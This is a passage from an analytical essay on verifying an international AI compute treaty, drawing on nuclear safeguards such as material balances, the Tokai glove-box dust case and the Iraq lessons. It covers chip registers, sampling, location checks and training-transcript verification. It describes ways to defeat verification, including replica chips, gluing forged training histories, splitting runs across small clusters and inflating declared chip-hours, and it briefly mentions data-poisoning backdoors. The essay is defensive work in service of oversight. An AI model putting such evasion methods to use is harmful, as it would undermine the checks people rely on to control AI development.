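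A patient state might take 150 grams a week, or about 8 kg a year. No single weekly balance would reveal this, so analysts add the weekly results to obtain the cumulative MUF. Each closing inventory is also the next opening inventory, so the intermediate inventories cancel out, and the sum of 52 weekly values is the MUF for the year, with the year's full uncertainty. The weekly values are still useful because they show when the total changed. An instrument that reads slightly too high every week makes the total drift in a straight line, while a diversion that begins in March changes the slope. Lovett recommends Page's test, a statistical procedure for detecting such changes. But if a state had taken the same amount every week since the plant opened, the slope would be constant, and analysts might blame the instrument.

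A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, cast doubt on how well near-real-time accountancy works in practice. In 2001 BNFL and Euratom, the European inspectorate, described the system there as "fully operational". In 2005 BNFL discovered that a broken pipe had spilled a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. The accounting staff noticed an unusual difference between the plutonium expected in the incoming fuel and the amount measured only eight months after the leak began, though this was still before the safety instruments gave any warning. Nobody had stolen anything, but the loss was about 24 significant quantities, and the delay was several times the one month that inspectors allow for detecting an abrupt diversion.

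Bulk plants therefore need seals and cameras as well as accounts. A seal on a tank can reveal that someone opened it, regardless of how much material they took. But Kuperman and colleagues note that seals and cameras cannot cover large parts of a reprocessing plant because there are too many pipes, valves and pumps. If the surveillance record of a bulk plant has a gap, a new measurement may not close it. Inspectors can recount fuel assemblies to find out whether one is missing, but a new balance at Rokkasho would probably not reveal a loss of 8 kg.

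### Plutonium dust at Tokai

A second plant at Tokai, which made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxide, had a discrepancy that took years to resolve. Soon after it opened in 1988, operators noticed that powder was collecting in the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium through built-in gloves. The IAEA uses the term "hold-up" for material that remains in the equipment. It requires operators to declare hold-up in the physical inventory, although they often have to estimate the amount. The Japanese operator, PNC, worked with the American laboratory Los Alamos on an instrument that could measure the powder while the boxes stayed assembled. Its readings had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent.

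By 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of this was dust, 15 per cent of 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so the instrument could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. According to Lyman, the IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, remove the dust and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, made the dispute public that May. *Japan's missing plutonium*, in The Independent, reported that the group asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure. Japanese officials then confirmed that the plutonium had accumulated as dust in 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994).

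The IAEA stated on 25 May that the plutonium was under full safeguards and had never been unaccounted for, and the British government told Parliament that it had full confidence in this assessment (Hansard, 1994). The agency had good reason to think it knew where the plutonium was. But its critics were asking how much was there, and the measurements were too poor to rule out a diversion.

PNC shut the plant down, recovered the dust and replaced old glove boxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, more than two years after the public disclosure, it announced that MUF had fallen below 10 kg. The clean-out supported the explanation that most of the plutonium had been stuck in the equipment, but the amount still unexplained could have been larger than one significant quantity.

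## Counting AI chips, declared and undeclared

AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted one by one and don't leave dust in the equipment. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should therefore be zero, as it should be for the fuel assemblies in a reactor. Making the first inventory is harder, because no government is known to have a complete list of the AI chips on its territory, and a treaty signed now would start with millions already sold.

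### A balance for chips

The reports required under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would supply every entry in a material balance, although the treaty does not write one out. Suppose a country registers 100,000 chips at the start. Over the next year it imports 8,000, exports 3,000 and destroys 450 failed chips, so its books show 104,550. If inspectors count 104,200, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 350 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, those 350 could complete a training run at the treaty's cap in 83 days.

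Inspectors would need a separate balance for each type of chip. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. According to the research group Epoch AI, these had the computing power of 2 million H100s. If inspectors counted only the total number of chips, an operator could replace new chips with the same number of old ones and remove most of the computing power without changing the count.

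Operators could also report working chips as broken and hide them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. The rate is rough because it is based on only about five replacements a year, but an operator who reported ten times as many failures would need to explain why. Scher and colleagues would require supervised destruction of scrapped chips rather than rely on such averages, and would forbid anyone to salvage or resell the parts without permission.

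Inspectors can compare the exports one country reports with the imports the other reports. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Under the draft treaty, both countries would have to agree the route and receipt of each shipment with the technical body, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

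Something close to a chip balance already exists for one company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found servers with about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 would be a very large MUF, but it does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the chips reached China.

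### Registers and factories

Existing American records would not be enough to fill a treaty register. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, can tell from licence applications and export filings how many chips companies have shipped, but it generally does not know how many are at a given site today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that only data centres with a special authorisation must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Many chips pass from Nvidia through server builders and distributors to small resellers worldwide, and each resale makes the original record less useful.

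Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Belfield would add a chain of custody, in which the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing, and random audits to check the registry's accuracy. This would give every company in the chain a reason to vet its customers. The system would work less well against a state that tells its own companies what to record.

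New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, that two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use, and that one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would follow each chip from the production of its logic and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Any factory where they could not track production would have to stop making AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly proposes that key suppliers register their plants with a central verifier.

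A state could evade these controls by under-reporting the output of declared machines, installing undeclared machines in a declared factory or building a secret factory, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Under-reporting would be risky if inspectors also monitored memory suppliers. Each chip model needs a fixed amount of memory, so an operator who hid a tenth of a factory's output would have to account for a tenth of its memory. A secret factory would need lithography machines, which inspectors would also be tracking. These checks would be weakest in China, which has its own emerging supply chain and would be both the state under inspection and one of the two inspecting powers.

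### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to look at every chip. The IAEA's formula for sampling cans of plutonium, n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), works here too, with N the number of chips on the register, D the number missing and β the accepted chance of overlooking the shortfall. Each missing chip has a probability of 1 − n/N of staying out of a random sample, so all D stay out with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D, which has to equal β. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the formula approximates an exact one and that the aim is to find at least one defective item. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing and inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, they must check

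100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300 chips.

They would find three gaps on average, enough to show that something is wrong but too few to estimate the size of the problem, so a full count would have to follow.

Detecting smaller shortfalls requires a much larger sample. To detect 100 missing chips with the same confidence, inspectors would have to check about 2,950. For 17 chips, just over the number that the draft treaty allows outside declared sites, they would have to check about 16,200, and a full count might be just as practical. The sample also grows with the size of the stock. If 1,000 chips are missing from a register of a million, the sample rises from 300 to about 3,000.

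The calculation assumes that the operator can neither predict which chips inspectors will choose nor prepare for the visit. Inspectors should therefore draw the serial numbers only after the operator has submitted the register. The calculation also assumes that inspectors can tell real chips from fakes, and a recent smuggling case shows that this assumption can fail badly.

According to the US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had many of them sent on to China and put thousands of non-working replicas in the company's warehouses to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a visit by US government inspectors, a contractor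 and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against the other two defendants were still unproven at that time.

If checking serial numbers exposes only half of the replicas, inspectors need a sample of 600 instead of 300. If it exposes none, no sample is large enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved the stickers. For stronger proof, they suggest switching a chip on and having it identify itself with the secret cryptographic key that advanced AI chips contain. A replica without the key would fail this test even if it had a sticker.

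Surveillance cameras recorded the two men working on the replicas. An inspectorate with its own cameras in the warehouse would have had evidence of the substitution without examining the stickers. It would also have seen the real servers leave, if the cameras were already running and nobody had tampered with them.

### Keeping chips in place during the count

A state with two data centres could try to show inspectors the same chips twice. If inspectors count the first site on Monday and the second on Thursday, the state has three nights to move servers between them. A thousand H100s fit in 125 standard servers of eight chips each, so this would not take a large convoy. A state could also borrow chips from a hidden store to replace missing ones on the day of a count. Matching serial numbers would expose both tricks, but only if each number were tied to the chip itself and not just to a sticker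 on it.

The IAEA prevents this in plutonium stores by sealing each container once an inspector has counted it. Inspectors could do the same with server racks, or visit all the sites at once. Under the draft treaty, nobody may move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, so inspectors can schedule the count for a week without transfers. The treaty also forbids parties to rotate small sets of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. A verifier could also send a fresh random number to every chip that is switched on, all at the same moment, and require a reply signed with the chip's own key. A chip in transit could not reply, and no chip could reply from two sites unless someone had extracted its key.

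The time a chip takes to reply to a server also shows the maximum distance between them. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives two milliseconds after the question, the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version of this method has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing one for a newer generation of chips. They put the cost at less than $1 million for the chips' built-in software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of trusted servers.

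An operator can slow a reply down, but this only makes the chip's location less certain. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could also use unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. This would deceive a verifier who assumed ordinary internet speeds, though not one who calculated with the speed of light. Taking control of one of the trusted servers would be a more serious attack. The method also cannot find chips that are in transit, in storage or switched off. Even when it works perfectly, a radius of 200 kilometres may be enough to show that a chip has not left Malaysia, but it cannot distinguish a declared data centre from a hidden one nearby.

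Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to hand over randomly chosen chips at a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it likely that the chips were already in the country. Again, this tests for smuggling across a border better than for concealment within a country, because an owner could bring a hidden chip to the embassy as easily as a declared one.

The US Congress may soon require some of these methods for exported chips. Under the Chip Security Act, the government would choose between inspections, company statements and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says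 Nvidia's representatives told him they could meet the requirements. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) objects that the bill refers only to "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that owners can move the evidence before the auditors arrive unless visits are random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, and it applies more strongly to a treaty, because a government may help the owner move the evidence.

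### What the opening inventory leaves out

If a state leaves a chip off its opening register, the chip is missing from both the books and the inspectors' count, so material unaccounted for (MUF) stays at zero however careful the inspectors are. A MUF of zero shows only that no registered chip has disappeared. To test whether the register was complete, a verifier needs information from outside the accounts.

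The best public estimates are still too rough for this. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its figures for who owns the world's AI chips after finding that it had not properly subtracted some of Oracle's chips from a residual category. The error was about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 per cent of the total, which implies a world stock of roughly 20 million at the time. The stock has grown considerably since then, and the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone would have added another tenth.

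Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is smaller than that bookkeeping error. Its central figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent of the world stock and a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The group used two methods to reach this figure. It counted alleged diversions of about 280,000 H100-equivalents from indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave 700,000.

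The two results are fairly close, but neither is based on a count of chips. The first calculation depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar, and allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The second calculation uses earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2025) found 132 offers of export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stocks implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

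Under a treaty, China could register smuggled chips along with the rest, since selling them is legal there. But Washington could not use its export records to check whether China had registered them all. If China held 660,000 smuggled chips and left one in a thousand off the register, those 660 chips could complete a training run at the cap in 44 days. The uncertainty in the estimate is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly two thousand times as many.

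### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA learned in Iraq that correct accounts of declared material do not rule out undeclared work. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and before 1991 inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material without finding any diversion. After the Gulf War they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where inspectors were checking declared fuel. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to heavy reliance on routine inspections of declared plants.

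The IAEA called its 1993 reform programme Programme 93+2 because it planned to finish within two years. It could introduce some of the measures, such as environmental sampling at places already open to inspectors, under existing agreements. Those that needed new legal authority became the Additional Protocol. Inspectors who use the protocol to visit places outside the declared plants normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The agency now combines inspection results with everything else it knows about a state, including the state's technical abilities and trade.

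An AI treaty could take the same approach by having parties declare what a data centre needs besides chips. Large electricity connections, transformers, cooling systems and fast network equipment all leave commercial records. A state hiding a data centre would then have to keep several sets of records consistent with each other and with satellite images and informants' reports. Extending the protocol to data centres is an inference from the nuclear case, though Scher and colleagues propose gathering much of the same information by other means.

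Environmental sampling is harder to replace. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth and analyse the microscopic particles it picks up. If a plant has declared only low-enriched uranium and the particles are highly enriched, the operator has to explain the discrepancy. The particles are very difficult to clean away, so a wipe can reveal work that ended years ago. Computation leaves no such residue. A chip that has spent a month on a forbidden training run is chemically the same as one that has answered customers' questions, and the heat from both dissipates. Heavy cables and cooling pipes in an empty hall may suggest that it once held a data centre, but they don't show what the chips did.

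### Searching for undeclared data centres

Scher and colleagues rate each search method by the size of the cluster it could find. The table gives their ratings for inspectors from other countries and their target dates for bringing each size of cluster under monitoring. The training times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity data | Supply-chain records |
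|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 289 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 5 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

The largest sites are easy to find because of their size, waste heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect finding sites below 100 to be quite difficult. But 1,000 chips are enough to reach the cap in a month, so satellites and electricity data become unreliable for sites that are still large enough to reach it.

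Their timetable would also leave the opening inventory incomplete for more than a year and a half, even if every government were honest. Parties must submit a complete register within 120 days, but the drafters expect it to take two years to find all the clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Each late discovery would look like a negative MUF, with more chips on hand than in the books. Inspectors would have to decide whether someone had overlooked the chips or hidden them.

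An H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A thousand of them would draw 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which a factory could hide in its ordinary electricity use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that training BLOOM, a large open language model, consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Infrared images can reveal waste heat, but inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Without that figure, a verifier cannot say how many aluminium smelters and university computing centres inspectors would have to visit for every hidden data centre they found.

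Supply-chain records are useful for tracking chip holdings of any size, since even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a traceable seller at some point. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors examine samples of the sales data. They also suggest monitoring the black market and the repair trade, because the records are weakest where smuggling has been heaviest.

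A cluster's size matters less when detection depends on whistleblowers. A hidden data centre needs researchers, electricians and cooling engineers, and any of them might report it. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size. They argue that a treaty this strict would come about only if many people already feared AI, and that some of those people would report violations. This is plausible for a private company in an open society, but the chance of a report, which nobody can measure in advance, may be much lower in a military project with carefully chosen staff and severe penalties for disclosure.

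A tip or a suspicious image is of little use unless inspectors can visit the site. The draft AI treaty therefore lets a party request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote against it. Under the draft, the Executive Council must approve challenge inspections, and its "proactive" decisions require consensus. If that rule applies to these approvals, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its intelligence services, but neither could force an inspection of the other.

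All this makes it hard to say how much a fruitless search proves. The odds calculation used for seals and cameras depends on d, the chance that the evidence would have revealed a violation. Engineers can estimate d for a seal by testing it, but nobody can test a nationwide search that way. If d were as low as the 25 per cent that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling, finding nothing would lower the odds of a hidden site by only a quarter, from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 13.

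### Training spread over small clusters

A state might not need a hidden data centre, because the draft permits sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites. Sixty-three such sets would contain 1,008 chips. If they could work together without loss of efficiency, they would reach the cap in 29 days, the same time as a single cluster of that size. At a fifth of that efficiency, they would need about five months. Each set would draw about 11 kilowatts and fit in an office or a cellar, where satellites would not detect it.

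Distance makes such a run difficult because chips in ordinary training constantly exchange large amounts of data. Over slower connections, they spend much of their time waiting unless the training method lets each group work longer before sharing results. To preserve this difficulty, Scher and colleagues would treat chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together or connected by fast links, and would limit the total memory of an unmonitored set. They would also ban research into training methods that could work outside monitored facilities. But an inspector who finds 16 chips in a cellar cannot tell from the count whether they belong to a larger network, and software for training across distant sites can be copied.

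Chip accounting could help here, because a thousand missing registered chips would leave the same gap in the balance whether they were in one hidden hall or 63 cellars. The draft loses some of this advantage by leaving small sets out of the register and asking parties only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and prevent owners from combining their chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip but expected few to be left over once the clusters were accounted for. If only one in a thousand of the 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's April estimate were left over, that would be 20,000, enough for about twenty such networks.

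Lowering the limit from 16 to 8, which the drafters mention as an option, would double the number of locations a violator needed. It would also subject many more owners to inspection and require inspectors to look for clusters that are even harder to find. Registering every chip as it leaves the factory would be more useful, although it would not cover chips already sold, which would remain a concern for a long time. If failures stayed at 0.45 per cent a year, more than 95 per cent of unregistered chips would still work after ten years. Faster chips would normally have made them obsolete by then, but the treaty would also ban the design of better chips.

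## Accounting for computation: what chip-hours were spent on

Counting chips does not show what they were used for, so inspectors also need to account for chip time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this compute accounting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the American research organisation RAND. The verifier establishes how much computing a data centre did and checks whether declared work accounts for nearly all of it. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, no such run took place there.

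### A balance for chip time

Baker and colleagues do not write this as a material balance, but it fits the form of the equation for material unaccounted for (MUF). The data centre takes the place of the material balance area, and the period might be a month or a quarter:

unaccounted computation = capacity − idle time − declared work that the verifier has confirmed.

A site with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the chips were idle for 60,000 chip-hours and the verifier confirms jobs that took 640,000, then 20,000 are unaccounted for. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is enough for 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, about 3 per cent of the treaty's cap.

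An operator could overstate idle time just as a plutonium plant could overstate its waste, so inspectors would have to check that entry too, for instance against electricity meter readings. They would also have to account for non-AI work, since the same chips can simulate the climate or test drug designs. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors or rerunning parts of it as a check.

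Chip-hours cannot be stored, so this equation, unlike the plutonium balance, has no closing stock that inspectors could check against the books. Every figure therefore has to come from a record made at the time. Monitoring has to produce the accounts in a data centre, whereas seals and cameras support them in a plutonium plant. If a week's records are missing, inspectors cannot fill the gap by measuring more carefully later.

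### A hidden run within the margin of error

Large data centres have the same problem as large reprocessing plants. In a 90-day quarter, 100,000 chips can do

100,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose inspectors can close the balance with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, as the IAEA expects for plutonium reprocessing. This uncertainty is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. If inspectors accept false alarms in 5 per cent of quarters with no hidden run, as in the Rokkasho example, the alarm threshold is 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A hidden run at the cap moves the expected balance by a third of a standard deviation, which raises the probability of an alarm from 5 to about 9 per cent. A hidden run would have to be ten times the cap for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a run at the cap, they would have to reduce the uncertainty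 to 0.1 per cent.

As with plutonium, more frequent balances help more against an abrupt violation than a protracted one. If all 100,000 chips worked on the forbidden run, a weekly balance with the same 1 per cent uncertainty would almost certainly reveal it, but an operator could instead use 322 chips for the whole quarter. Inspectors could add up the weekly results, and if the errors were independent from week to week, the chance of detection would rise to about 31 per cent. If the same wrong assumption caused the error every week, adding up the results would not help.

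Wrong assumptions are likely, because inspectors cannot easily tell how fast a chip is computing. According to Baker and colleagues, chips can run at below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their theoretical speed, depending on the job and the software. Chips also often repeat calculations during training because this uses less memory than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference may be innocent, but it is five times the cap.

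### Training transcripts

Inspectors can check individual jobs instead of relying on the total. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The developer would first give the verifier only cryptographic commitments, short fingerprints (hashes) that reveal nothing useful about the files but would no longer match if anyone altered them. Later the verifier would choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, rerun the training steps from the earlier one, and check whether the result matches the later one.

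A matching segment proves that the declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not where the first checkpoint came from. A developer could report a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP as several shorter runs, each below the cap and starting from the previous run's final weights. Shavit would therefore require every run to begin from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short number, the seed. Developers would also commit to their data and settings before training starts, so they could not invent a history afterwards to fit the finished model.

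Shavit proposes connecting transcripts to particular chips by having the chips' built-in software record a hash of the weights in memory at random moments. Inspectors would then pick chips from the register, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts that explain them. If each chip records a hash every ten days on average, Shavit's formula implies that inspectors would have to examine about 250 of 100,000 chips a month to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run. This estimate holds only for runs that reach twice the cap, because a hash recorded before a run passes the cap is not evidence of a violation. Many chips already sold may lack the necessary security features.

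Re-running jobs also raises the chance of detecting a hidden run. Suppose commitments cover all 216 million of the site's chip-hours in the example quarter, and the operator hides a run at the cap behind false declarations. The run takes 694,000 chip-hours, so 0.32 per cent of the declared work is false. If inspectors repeat the work of 930 randomly chosen chip-hours, they have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one false one, compared with a 9 per cent chance of detecting the run from the balance. The difference arises because the error in a total grows with the size of the site, whereas a repeated job either matches or does not. Re-running thus makes verifying computation more like counting fuel assemblies and less like measuring plutonium in a pipe.

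Most of the jobs in a data centre may be inference rather than training. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running a random sample of users' requests, which would require the operator to store the requests and answers. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of inference. However, keeping users' requests for inspectors, including medical questions, raises privacy concerns.

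Secrecy is a greater obstacle, since a transcript contains everything a rival would need to copy the model. Shavit proposes using a small cluster of chips that both sides have examined, with no connection to the outside. The developer would load the files there, the cluster would check them against the commitments and rerun the chosen segments, and only the verdict would leave. Nobody has built such a facility for two rival governments. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think one could be built within a few years with a serious effort.

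### Forged histories

The figure of 930 chip-hours assumes that a false declaration always fails when inspectors repeat the work and that it contains many false segments, but a forger may need only one. In a "gluing" attack, a developer joins the start of one genuine run to the end of another and leaves out the secret training that came before the second part. Every segment is correct except the one at the join, which a random sample will probably miss.

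Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests cheap enough to apply to every segment. They found that a model briefly remembers the examples it has just trained on. To measure this, a verifier compares the model's average prediction error on examples it has never seen with its error on an example from the declared data:

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on the declared example.

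In an honest transcript, this value jumps at the checkpoint just after the model trained on the example, then slowly declines. The test needs only 1 per cent of the data, and all the new checks together use 1.3 per cent as much computation as training.

Choi and colleagues also make the seed depend on the data. The developer hashes every example, then hashes the results together with a number it chooses. The final hash determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one example scrambles the order, which prevents the developer from arranging the data so that training arrives at weights chosen in advance.

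The team tested these defences on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. When they joined two GPT-2 training runs, the model's memory of earlier data stopped at the join. When they disguised the join by blending the weights gradually, the blended checkpoints showed no memory of the data they were supposed to have been trained on. The test also detected when the developer had skipped even a small part of the declared data.

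When the team added 50% more data to one segment, the memory test showed nothing unusual, because a verifier cannot test for examples it does not know about. The weights did change by a suspicious amount, and repeating the segment exposed the forgery. But a developer who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments can escape detection. This matters more for preventing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a small number of examples can plant, than for enforcing a limit on computation, because small additions use little computation.

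Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap for a treaty. The model generates its own training data during training, so developers cannot commit to that data in advance, and the defence based on the seed does not work. The experiments were also tiny. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per word fragment, or roughly 1/150,000 of the cap. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and expect others to find new attacks.

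Baker and colleagues describe one such attack, in which the developer submits "training" code that only copies prepared weights from a data file. They propose that inspectors split the code into the standard steps of training and supply some of those steps themselves, which would leave the developer fewer places to hide anything.

### Getting the same result twice

All these checks become weaker if an honest repetition gives a different result. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small units, and the order in which they finish can vary. Over a long training run, the differences grow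 until the original run and the repetition have different weights.

Choi and colleagues dealt with this by accepting results that were close enough, and in their experiments the random differences were small compared with the effects of cheating. Exact repetition would leave a forger no margin to exploit. It would also make disputes easier to settle, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains. The trainer and an auditor who repeats the run each combine the hashes of their checkpoints into a tree with a single hash at the top. If the top hashes differ, they follow the differing branches down to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only one segment. Without exact repetition the procedure always fails, because the hashes differ even when both runs are honest.

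That paper's remedy is to calculate with extra digits and then round. *Verde* (2025) objects that errors in the extra digits can carry over into the digits that are kept, and fixes the order of the operations instead. Most later work has taken this approach, and the slowdown it causes has shrunk quickly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) traces the change to September 2025, when the company Thinking Machines Lab showed that a model may answer the same question differently twice because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. Software soon removed this effect while slowing inference by about 34 per cent. For training, *DASH* (2026) reports a slowdown of up to 37.9 per cent and recovers part of it through better scheduling.

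In June 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it had made the main calculations in both training and inference exactly repeatable, "with minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek did this to find faults more easily, so developers have their own reasons to adopt the technique, and a treaty would not have to impose all of it. Exact repetition may also help with reinforcement learning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make the software that generates the training material agree bit for bit with the software that trains on it. An inspector could then regenerate the material from a declared checkpoint, though the developer still could not commit to it in advance.

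Repeating a calculation is easier on the same type of chip than on a different one, which would matter to two governments that each distrust the other's chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for one type of calculation within a model. For *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s and published the data, the code, a hash for every training step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a whole training step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the same bits.

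This is the closest anyone has come to a full training transcript, but producing it was slow. The software ran at about a fifth of the speed of an ordinary version, even without the hashing, which took another six seconds per step, or about a fifth of the total time. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the hashing time. At the speeds they report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a step and two and a half years to repeat the whole run, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. The run took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than the 10^22 that the draft treaty would allow without permission. It shows that the method works, but a run at the cap, about 10^24 FLOP, would be some 200 times larger.

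### Real work, inflated hours

Even an exact match proves only that the declared calculation produces the declared result, not that it kept the chips busy for as long as the operator says. An operator could declare that a job ran on slow, exactly repeatable software while secretly using a faster way to compute the same bits. Inspectors would confirm every step, and the operator would have spare chip time for something else.

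Baker and colleagues describe several ways an operator could inflate its declared chip-hours. It could claim to have run a job more times than it did, so inspectors should look for near-duplicates and expect operators to reuse stored results. It could answer users' requests with a shortcut that needs less computation than the declared model, which inspectors could counter by asking for the model's intermediate results. Or it could declare code containing useless calculations that the chips never carried out. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest to counter, because inspectors would have to analyse the code to find the parts that do nothing.

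To limit the damage, the verifier could credit each job only with the time it would take on efficient software. Baker and colleagues express this as

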